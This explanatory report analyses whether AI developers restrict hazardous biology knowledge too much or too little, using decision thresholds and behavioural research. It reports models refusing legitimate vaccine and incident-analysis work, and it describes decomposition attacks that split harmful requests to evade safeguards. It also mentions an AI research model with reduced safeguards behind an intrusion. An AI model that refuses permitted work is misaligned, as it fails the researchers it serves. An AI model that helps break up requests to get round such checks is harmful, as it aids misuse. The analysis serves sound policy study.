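# Does unequal measurement push AI developers to restrict too much knowledge or too little?

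## Restricting what an AI model knows, and the two predictions about error

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide how much hazardous knowledge those models may hold or share. A knowledge restriction is any step that keeps a model from holding or sharing certain knowledge. The most visible restrictions concern biology, where much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Developers sometimes block work they should have helped with, and sometimes make the opposite mistake. Observers disagree about which mistake developers tend towards, and much of the disagreement depends on what a developer can count. Complaints and revenue are easier to count than research that nobody did or an epidemic that has not happened. This gap between the costs and benefits a developer counts and those it does not is called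 the measurability asymmetry.

A scientist designing a vaccine might ask a model, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?", a question from *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025). The scientist needs the answer because a vaccine has to show the immune system something it can learn to recognise. An attacker who wants a virus to escape the immune system could ask the same question in the same words. A model would refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, so the attacker splits that request into harmless-looking questions, including this one. This is called a decomposition attack. The scientist and the attacker differ in who they are and what they want, but the model usually has only their word for either.

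In a 2026 forum post, *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher in Nigeria described how AI restrictions limited legitimate work. The government had called for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The researcher wanted to use the genetic sequences of local strains to design an epitope, the fragment of a virus that the immune system recognises. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped with the design, and the lab is now ready to prepare the epitopes for evaluation as a vaccine. The post does not include the prompts, so readers cannot judge how close they came to anything dangerous.

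Biologists faced the same overlap long before AI. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Dangerous work can also look like ordinary research. For *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 46 fictional tasks that look like real research but conceal a biosecurity problem, and included 61 routine analyses adapted from published papers for comparison.

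### The tools of restriction

Developers call these measures safeguards or mitigations. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, catalogued them in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Five of them are most relevant here.

**Data filtering** removes selected material from a model's training data. Some developers of specialised biology models, which learn from DNA instead of text, excluded virology data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). But the data may still be on the web, and anyone who can modify the model can train it on that data later.

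**Unlearning** alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Wybitul notes that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many methods mask the knowledge instead of removing it. When unlearning or filtering does work, it restricts the knowledge for every user, so a vaccine designer loses access along with an attacker.

**Trained refusal** leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it to decline certain requests. The model can take context into account, such as a user's statement that they work in a hospital lab, but an attacker can type the same statement.

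A **safeguard classifier** is a separate, smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. Some developers add a **fallback**, which passes the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic uses a fallback for much of biology in its Claude Fable models. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

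**Verified access** gives checked users a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The approved uses it lists include vaccine development. Anthropic offers two versions of the same underlying model. The public can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, and vetted life scientists can apply for the less restricted version described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Wybitul puts commercial identity services at under $2 per user, but checking whether someone can handle dangerous knowledge responsibly is harder, because the relevant certificates do not exist in every country and a scheme built on them could shut out legitimate researchers.

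### Two errors, and a trap in the word "false"

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. When a model itself declines a harmless or legitimate request, this is usually called over-refusal.

Developers use "false positive" more narrowly. Anthropic defines it as a classifier firing on content that is "out-of-scope", and it treats dual-use research, including virology, as in scope. In its report on a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic likewise counts as cybersecurity false positives only uses "the classifier is not intended to block". So when a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question, Anthropic can count that as a correct result. In principle, a developer could reduce its false positive rate to zero while blocking every virologist. Blocking them may be the right policy, but the false positive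 rate cannot show whether it is.

Both errors can also occur at once. A filter that cannot distinguish the vaccine designer from the attacker will block some vaccine designers and let some attackers through, however strict the developer makes it. Changing how strict it is reduces one error but increases the other, while better information about users reduces both. The dispute about measurability is mostly about whether developers, given the tools they have, block more than they should or less.

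### Who notices what

The consequences of a restriction fall into four groups.

| What is at stake | Who notices | When |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of blocking that reach the developer: complaints, lost customers | Support, product and sales staff | Within days, or at the end of the quarter |
| Costs of blocking that do not reach it: research never done, treatments that come late or not at all | At most the researcher who gave up; patients almost never | Years later, if ever |
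| Harms that investigators can trace to a model | Victims and police, then courts, the press and the developer | After the harm |
| Harms that remain only probabilities | Nobody directly; risk assessors estimate them | Before any harm, with nothing yet to observe |

Researchers' complaints about blocked work are easy to find. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a biomedical researcher who had subscribed for about three years objected that the system kept blocking ordinary academic work. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped to write the Wintermute benchmark, calls his daily experience with the leading models "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. The companies do hear these complaints. Anthropic has a feedback button and says that reports of wrong blocks help it narrow its safeguards,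 and OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". But a complaint does not always lead to a fix, and the forum poster had reported essentially the same problem a year earlier.

The Lassa fever case is known only because the researcher found another model and wrote about it. If a lab met the same block and dropped the project, there would be no public record. The loss would fall on future patients, who are not customers and would not know they had anything to complain about. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides.

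If investigators found in the logs that a model had helped with an attack, its developer would face lawsuits and very bad press. The developer can shift some of the legal costs by contract. For example, OpenAI's verified-access terms require most customers to cover third-party claims when someone uses the access in breach of the terms. But the victims of a large attack might still lose far more than any company or customer could pay, and an attacker who spread the questions over several models might leave no clear evidence pointing to any of them.

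A 2026 case shows why the fourth group is the strangest to reason about. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report, Anthropic cut off a group of researchers whose activity looked close to bioweapons research. They had got round the company's geographic limits and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether they meant to make a deadly pathogen, and possibly no one will ever find out. The block may have prevented something terrible, or it may only have stopped somebody's research.

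### The two views as predictions

One view holds that the asymmetry makes developers restrict too much. A company would be blamed for a catastrophe that began with its chatbot, and might not survive it, while nobody is blamed for a cure that never arrives. Staff who approve a release can easily picture the disaster and the inquiry afterwards, but they do not see the projects abandoned because of restrictions, so they keep adding restrictions even when new ones do more harm than good. This can happen without anyone being timid or dishonest. Complaints do not correct it, since they express users' irritation and not patients' losses. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a polemic from June 2026, extends the worry to governments, arguing that a company's alarming public claims about biology could bring harsh regulation and slow the discovery of new therapies.

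The opposing view is that the same company restricts too little. A block costs the company money at once, because users complain and some leave for a rival, and the loss is visible in the sales figures. The benefit is a small reduction in the chance of an enormous harm (a tail harm), so in almost every year the money seems wasted. Most of the victims would be outsiders, and even a developer that cares about them has to compete with others that may care less. Each small loosening looks reasonable because it removes a known annoyance and adds a risk that nobody can see. On this view, complaints gradually weaken the safeguards.

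Evidence can count for or against both predictions. If developers restrict too much, we would expect independent biologists who examine blocked requests to find that most are legitimate and that the answers would have given an attacker little uplift, meaning little improvement on what the attacker could do with existing tools. We would also expect restrictions to stay in place even when evidence of danger weakens, and serious misuse attempts not to rise when restrictions are relaxed. If developers restrict too little, we would expect testers to get seriously useful help towards a weapon from released models with modest effort, and developers to loosen safeguards after complaints or a rival's launch without having learned anything new about the danger.

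Some observations that look decisive fit both views. If a developer relaxes a block after many complaints, the change might be a correction of an excess, or it might be the erosion that the opposing view predicts. Telling them apart requires knowing what the developer now allows and what it had learned about the risk. A record without catastrophes also fits both views, because a policy that carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year would go ten years without one about 99 times in 100.

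### Too much or too little compared with what

What counts as restricting "too much" depends on the standard. A user may mean that the model blocks more than suits their work, and a company may mean that it blocks more than its policy intended. To make the two views comparable, this report weighs all the harms and benefits to society, no matter who they fall on. Over-restriction means blocking more than would be best by that standard, and under-restriction means blocking less.

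Refusal rates alone cannot show whether developers restrict too much knowledge or too little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard blocks a million legitimate requests a year and each block costs society $20 in lost work, for a total of $20 million. Suppose it also lowers the yearly chance of an attack costing $1 trillion. If it lowers that chance by one in 100,000, the expected saving is $10 million and the safeguard is too strict. If it lowers it by one in 10,000, the expected saving is $100 million and the safeguard is well worth having. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. The answer depends on how much the safeguard lowers the chance of an attack, which no developer can measure from its logs.

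A low rate proves just as little, because every query or session counts equally toward it. Wybitul estimates that asking for verification on every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries, and calls the effect on usefulness minimal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. All the queries a virologist or an attacker makes in a day might fall within that small share.

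The standard also has to account for what people do after a block. The Lassa researcher asks what a safeguard has achieved if another model answers the question. If an equally good answer is easy to get elsewhere, the block does little to protect anyone or to hinder the researcher. Both effects are larger when the model is better than any available alternative.

### What each kind of evidence can show

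Theory can show how uncounted losses move the line between allowing and blocking, and which assumptions move it in each direction, but not which assumptions hold inside a company. Experiments on people come closer to answering that question because they record how individuals weigh a rare disaster against losses nobody sees, though the participants seldom have revenue targets. Research in law and economics identifies who bears the losses from misuse and who gains from science, and therefore which losses a profit-seeking firm has reason to ignore.

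Estimates of misuse risk and of lost research bear directly on whether developers restrict too much or too little, and would settle the question if they were accurate enough. The Wintermute benchmark and the one in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* test models for both errors, answering dangerous questions and refusing benign ones. Because the testers choose the questions, however, the scores are weak evidence of how often dangerous and benign questions come up in real use. Restrictions that users cannot see are a useful special case, since users don't complain about blocks they never notice. The biology block in Claude Fable 5 is a documented case of a developer publicly setting a restriction and later changing it. Company policies, financial filings and model reports show what developers say they measure, which gives some indication of what they leave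 out.

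## How unequal measurement moves the line between allowing and blocking

Suppose a developer has to either answer or block a biology question. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, meaning that the sender will use the answer to hurt people. Answering a harmful request does harm H, and answering a harmless one brings benefit B, such as a few hours saved in a lab. Blocking the request brings neither the harm nor the benefit.

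The expected value of answering is (1 − p)B − pH. Society should block the request when that value is negative, which happens when pH is larger than (1 − p)B. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)H gives a rule:

Block when p/(1 − p) > B/H.

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful, and the right side is the threshold. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so odds of 1 in 1,000 mean a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

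Medicine has used this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they know if the patient is ill. Blocking corresponds to treating, and a harmful request corresponds to an ill patient. A doctor should treat even at a low probability of illness if the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly. Likewise, a developer should block even at a low probability of harm if the answer is worth little and the possible attack is terrible.

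If B = $50 and H = $10 million, the threshold is 50/10,000,000, or odds of 1 in 200,000. These figures, like all the values of a and b below, are illustrative. At that threshold, 200,000 harmless users lose $50 each for every attacker the developer stops, and their total loss of $10 million equals H. So even a correct policy can block as many as 200,000 harmless users for each attacker.

Choosing B and H involves a value judgement. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how AI models handle dual-use cybersecurity requests, leaves that judgement open by setting no single correct threshold for refusing.

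### What changes when the developer counts only part

Now suppose the developer counts only a share a of the benefit, because most of it goes to patients and other outsiders, and gives the harm a weight b. The developer blocks when bpH is larger than a(1 − p)B, which means:

Block when p/(1 − p) > (a/b)(B/H).

Unequal measurement can make a developer restrict too much or too little, depending only on the ratio of a to b. A developer that counts a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm draws the line where society would, even though it ignores 90% of both. If a is smaller than b, the developer's threshold is too low and it restricts too much. If a is larger than b, the threshold is too high and it restricts too little.

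| Who decides | a | b | Blocks above odds of | Request with odds of 1 in 100,000 | Request with odds of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 1 | 1 in 200,000 | Blocks ($50 benefit, $100 expected harm) | Answers ($50 benefit, $10 expected harm) |
| Lax developer | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 | Answers (counts $5 and $1) | Answers (counts $5 and $0.10) |
| Strict developer | 0.1 | 3 | 1 in 6 million | Blocks (counts $5 and $300) | Blocks (counts $5 and $30) |

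Both developers count a tenth of the benefit, yet the lax one costs society about $50 in expectation when it answers the riskier request, and the strict one costs society about $40 when it blocks the safer one. People who think developers restrict too much often point out that nobody counts the lost research. They are probably right, but a small value of a doesn't show whether developers restrict too much or too little unless we also know b.

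The weight b may be below 1 because the law leaves many victims uncompensated, or above 1 because vivid disasters frighten people out of proportion to their probability. It may also vary with the size of the harm. Bad press after a small incident can cost a company more than the victims lost, but no company can lose more than it is worth, however many people die. The same developer could therefore be too strict about moderate harms and too lax about the largest ones. Even a can be above 1, because a developer loses a whole subscription when a user leaves for a rival after a single block, while society loses almost nothing if the rival answers the question.

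The nearest published parallel to a and b is again medical. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for patients who do not value harms and benefits equally. Its example is anticoagulants, which prevent new blood clots but can cause bleeding. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot should start treatment only when a clot is twice as likely as it would need to be for a patient who minds both equally, so the weight multiplies the threshold just as a/b does. The parallel is imperfect because patients bear the consequences themselves, which makes an unequal weight a legitimate preference, while a developer's weights apply mostly to what happens to other people.

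Commey (2026) reaches the same conclusion about direction in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic analysis of when a laboratory should withhold a dual-use model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can copy them once they are public. In this analysis, the laboratory maximises its profit minus a share of the harm, and that share is b. It may restrict more than society should if it earns subscription revenue by keeping a model on its own servers and ignores what outside defenders would have done with it. It may restrict too little if it publishes the weights to win users or undercut a competitor while outsiders suffer the misuse. Commey also accounts for the money a developer can make by restricting, which a and b leave out. That profit could lead it to over-restrict even if a and b were equal.

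Asking developers for their a and b would probably not work. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observed that health care decision makers are often unwilling to reveal the ratio of benefits to harms behind their thresholds, or don't know it. Outsiders can try to infer the ratio from what a developer blocks, but they need p, B and H to do so.

### Many consumers, few researchers

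A developer might not count every user's benefit equally. Complaints and cancellations from millions of consumers show up in the company's figures, while those from a few virologists hardly do.

Suppose B and H stay as before and b is 0.1 for everyone, but a is 0.5 for consumers and 0.02 for researchers. The developer then blocks consumers only above odds of 1 in 40,000, a threshold five times too high, and blocks researchers above odds of 1 in 1 million, a threshold five times too low. It restricts consumers too little and researchers too much, and an average across all its users would hide both errors.

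If measurement drives the restrictions, we would expect developers to loosen them first on the topics that draw the most complaints, and only later for specialists. Among specialists, we would expect drug companies with large contracts to get relief before academics, and a lab like the one in Nigeria that worked on Lassa fever to get it last. But the same order might be correct policy, since specialist questions can be more dangerous. This order supports the over-restriction view only if independent experts find that the questions still restricted are no riskier than those the developers now allow.

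A developer that applies one threshold to everybody can also err in both directions without any bias. In drug approval, for example, the usual standard for clinical trials accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the burden of each disease to calculate what that chance ought to be. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, so the standard is far too strict for that disease. They got 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the standard is too lax there.

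Their analysis also tests a popular argument that regulators restrict too much. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece about the FDA, the American drug regulator, argues that newspapers write about the people a bad drug kills, while those who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". In the terms used here, the FDA has a small a and a large b. The piece cites an early version of the same research as support for calling the FDA far too conservative. The published results support that claim for pancreatic cancer but contradict it for prostate cancer. The argument about incentives, though plausible, did not predict the direction of the error for every disease, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so for every kind of hazardous knowledge.

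### Before and after an incident

The weight b can also change quickly. If a stays at 0.1, a rise in b from 0.01 to 3 makes the threshold 300 times stricter. A disaster could turn the lax developer in the table into the strict one within a month.

Companies near hurricanes react similarly. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American firms that were close to a disaster area but escaped damage. One hurricane doesn't help predict whether another will soon follow, so these firms had no new reason to worry. Their managers nevertheless increased cash reserves by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average, over the following year. Firms that a hurricane did hit lost about $14 million in market value, so the undamaged firms had set aside roughly the full loss for an event with a 6% chance of happening. Over the next year,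 the reserves fell back to their old level. Managers reacted the first and second time a hurricane came close, but not after that.

If b behaves like this, a developer will be too lax before an incident and too strict for a year or two afterwards. But a developer can learn something from an AI incident, unlike from a hurricane. An attack planned with a chatbot is evidence that p is higher than people thought, so a stricter policy may be right. Dessaint and Matray argued that managers who had really learned something from a hurricane would have kept the extra cash. By the same reasoning, restrictions that come from learning should last and spread to comparable hazards, while those that come from fright should cluster around whatever was in the news and fade without new evidence.

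OpenAI's conduct around a mass shooting shows how hard it is to apply this test. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police, because the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. Later in February, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that it had made the threshold more flexible and would now refer the same account. That looks like a jump in b, but according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the letter dated the change to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. OpenAI had not answered the broadcaster's questions about the exact date.

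Police referrals don't restrict knowledge either. A closer example is OpenAI's announcement on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason, even if the information is available elsewhere online. One more copy of public information seems unlikely to add much harm, and historians and journalists lose a useful tool, so the policy seems to reflect a high b or a low a. But OpenAI may have learned that detailed reconstructions feed a fixation on violence in a way that search results do not. Its public figures are little help in choosing between these explanations. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline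 for the number of referrals, so readers cannot tell whether it rose after the shooting.

### When the classifier gets better

Developers often announce that their safeguards now block fewer harmless requests. This can happen because the classifier has become more accurate or because the developer has become more lax, and someone who fears under-restriction may assume the latter.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses breast cancer screening to show the difference between moving a threshold and improving the evidence. If radiologists act whenever they estimate at least a 5% probability of cancer, they catch 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they act at 2%, they catch 95% but wrongly alarm 50%. Only better evidence, such as a sharper image or a statistical rule that combines the signs of cancer more accurately,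 can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms.

By those numbers, a developer that lowers its false positive rate from 50% to 20% only by moving its threshold now misses 20% of harmful requests instead of 5%. If it built a better classifier, it may still miss only 5%. Judging whether the developer has become lax therefore requires the miss rate as well as the false positive rate.

Swets and his co-authors also give a formula for the best threshold on the evidence itself. The threshold is the odds that a case is harmless, before anyone looks at the evidence, multiplied by the ratio of benefits and costs, which here is B/H. Suppose one biology request in a million is harmful. Society should then block a request if its features are more than about 5 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The lax developer would wait until they were 50 times as common. The strict developer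 would answer a request only if its features were at least six times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones, so it would block even an average request.

How much classifiers can improve is uncertain. Swets and his colleagues describe a statistical rule, built from 134 possible risk factors, for predicting violence by people leaving psychiatric hospitals. Within 20 weeks, 4% of the patients it rated low-risk and 44% of those it rated high-risk committed a violent act. The rule did much better than clinicians' unaided judgement, which one study found to be barely better than chance for men and no better for women. Even so, most of the high-risk group did nothing violent. The researchers could also check the later behaviour of hundreds of patients. An AI developer, by contrast, has almost no confirmed bioweapon attackers to learn from, so it has to train its classifier mostly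 on people's opinions about what looks dangerous.

### Rewarding the task that someone can measure

So far we have treated the developer as a single decision maker with one threshold. In a real company, the threshold depends on many employees, whose pay and promotion depend partly on what their managers can measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

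Their leading example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Teachers have limited time, so drilling for the test leaves less for encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing, which the test does not measure. A bonus for scores raises the reward for drilling but not for the other work, so teachers shift their time towards drilling. The bonus can make the overall education worse even as scores improve.

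Apart from a correction for risk, the best bonus for measured work is V₁ − dV₂, where V₁ is the value of an extra unit of measured work, V₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the two tasks don't compete for effort, d is zero and the employer can reward the measured task at its full value. The more strongly they compete, the smaller the best bonus, and it can be negative.

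Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition covers an extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for speed makes the builder stop taking care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus. The result assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. A builder who did nothing without one would need a different contract.

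Both sides of the dispute about AI restrictions can use this theory. If managers reward revenue and falling complaints, staff will loosen the safeguards too far, because nobody measures how well they prevent attacks that haven't been seen. If managers reward the share of test attacks that the safeguards stop, staff will block too much, because nobody measures how well they help with research. A developer can count both complaints and test results, so the theory predicts which mistake staff will make only if we know which measure affects promotions.

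Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies. An employer who cannot reward the unmeasured task can restrict the task that competes with it. For example, a developer might forbid product teams to loosen a biology block without a separate risk review. An employer can also give the easily measured work to one person and the hard-to-measure work to another. Dividing the work this way would be less effective at an AI developer than in a school, because the product and safety teams both want to move the same threshold, and somebody still has to decide between them.

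Fast-food franchising suggests when strong rewards are safe. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants under a chain's name, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus. Franchisees also own the restaurant's future value, so they lose money if they neglect the restaurant to raise this month's sales. By analogy, strong revenue targets are less dangerous at a developer that would have to pay for most of the harm its models do.

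### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each request separately, so it is a poor guide to decomposition attacks. If an attack needs 20 answers, each question may fall well below the threshold while the whole set lies far above it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, find that existing refusal rules can fail when users split up their requests, and that the same rules over-restrict legitimate defenders. Judging requests separately also affects researchers who need a series of answers. If a safeguard blocked 5% of harmless questions at random, a project that needed 20 answers would get all of them only 36% of the time. Both problems would be smaller if the developer judged the user's whole history instead of a single question.

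The formula also assumes that a block prevents all of the harm and destroys all of the benefit. In practice, blocked users look for another model. Suppose a block prevents only 10% of the harm, because most attackers find a substitute, but destroys 50% of the benefit, because most researchers have more trouble finding one. The correct threshold then rises fivefold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 40,000, and a developer that ignores substitutes will be too strict.

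Commey's analysis focuses on this problem. Under its assumptions, a restriction gives sophisticated attackers better access than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's illustrative rates, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Opportunistic attackers lack the means to look for one, so a restriction keeps nearly all its value against them. Substitutes may become available soon. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 finding that the best downloadable models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

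Defenders can lose time even when a substitute exists. In the same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and had records of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

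Nobody knows H precisely, and this matters even for a developer that counts everything. Suppose there is a 90% chance that H is $1 million and a 10% chance that it is $91 million. The average is $10 million, so the correct threshold is still 1 in 200,000. A developer that used the most likely value, $1 million, would set the threshold at 1 in 20,000, which is ten times too lax. Estimates of p are no more precise. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the field lacks a systematic way to turn tests of safeguards into usable estimates of risk.

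Finally, a developer may not be weighing harm against benefit. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will do whatever satisfies them, which may have little to do with safety. In that case b depends on both how bad a danger is and how well outsiders know about it. A developer might block every question that names a famous pathogen but answer questions about a more dangerous, little-known method.

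## Experiments on how people weigh rare disasters and unseen losses

Outsiders can rarely observe the weights a and b that a developer gives to benefits and harms. But psychologists have measured how individuals weigh rare harms, and both sides of the dispute rely on their results. People generally give a rare disaster too much weight when they read about it or picture it, and too little when they judge it from their own experience.

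### Disasters that come easily to mind

The over-restriction view assumes that staff overestimate disasters they can easily picture. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because words that start with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K in third place. In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly judged the more famous group to be larger.

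Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used words and names, and for disasters they offered only an argument. When an event seems unique, people judge its probability by imagining how it could happen, and one compelling story can make the event seem likely and stop them from thinking of other stories. A threat model, a written account of how an attack might unfold, is such a story. Developers have many of these stories about bioweapons and few about research that a refusal prevented, though the Lassa fever case could serve as one.

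Availability can also make people too calm. Tversky and Kahneman cite research on flood plains, where managers treated the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. An AI developer could similarly underestimate the risk of an engineered pandemic if it has so far experienced nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot.

If developers judge risks partly by how easily examples come to mind, their models should refuse questions about notorious pathogens more often than questions about equally dangerous but obscure ones. Testers can check this by comparing refusal rates.

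### Fear without arithmetic

Availability distorts people's estimates of probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion can also make people largely ignore probability. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine facing either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it.

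| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a $20 penalty | Median payment to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

If payment were proportional to probability, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance. Participants offered about 70 times that. For the cash penalty, the same calculation gives a factor of only five or six. A factor of 70 would be large enough to matter for AI restrictions, since the strict developer in the earlier table weighted harm 30 times as heavily as benefit. However, participants did not have to give up anything as valuable as vaccine research to avoid the shock.

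Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose by 173% if the cancer was described plainly and by 81% if it was described gruesomely. That fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In another study Sunstein cites, which is closer to a decision about releasing a model, people making hypothetical, risky management decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities.

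Probability neglect can also lead to under-restriction. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people treated a risk below some level as zero and paid far too much to cover a risk above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. That is 1 in 4 million, but at two trips a day for 70 years it adds up to about 1 in 80. A developer can make the same mistake if it considers requests one at a time. The chance that a particular biology question comes from an attacker seems negligible, while the chance that at least one of a year's questions does may seem alarming. Staff who review single requests could therefore dismiss a risk that alarms colleagues who write the annual risk assessment, even if both groups use the same figures.

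Sunstein also expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by being cautious. Frequent flyers, for example, were willing to give up less money and time to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. This supports the claim that unequal measurement matters. If developers could see the research their restrictions prevent, they would probably think harder about how likely a disaster is.

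### Harm by action and harm by inaction

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They then asked for the highest vaccine risk at which people would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any risk below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people's limit was well below 9 in 10,000. Among these people the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk.

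Baron and Ritov call this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. It supports the claim that a company minds a death its model contributed to more than a death caused by a treatment arriving too late. But the average effect is modest. A reluctant participant counted one vaccine death as roughly two flu deaths, and a developer with the same bias would set its threshold only twice as strictly as it should. The participants who accepted no risk are more worrying, because a developer who thought like them would block anything that could conceivably help an attacker.

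Psychologists also disagree about what these studies show. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether reluctance to vaccinate is evidence of a bias towards omission.

Even if omission bias is real, its direction depends on what a developer regards as doing nothing. Releasing a model is an act, and refusing a request can feel like an omission, so at launch the bias favours restriction. Once a model is answering virology questions, adding a new block is an act, so the bias favours leaving the model alone. Baron and Ritov describe earlier experiments in which people had to act to keep things as they were and preferred to let them change, so the bias was mostly towards inaction rather than the status quo. Omission bias would therefore make a developer slow to correct either too much restriction or too little after launch.

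People's judgement of an act also depends on what they know about the alternative. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked about a decision to change a production process. People rated changing the process above leaving it alone when the decision maker did not know how things had turned out, but below it when the decision maker learned that leaving it alone would have worked even better. A developer that blocks a research project almost never learns what the project would have achieved, so it has little reason to regret the block.

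### Who gets the blame

The over-restriction view also assumes that fear of blame influences decisions. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The "invisible graveyard" argument about drug regulators relies on a similar asymmetry.

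Weaver's argument is about elected politicians and is not an experiment. It also leaves open which losses the public will notice. A manager might loosen the safeguards for fear of complaints this quarter, or tighten them for fear of a future inquiry.

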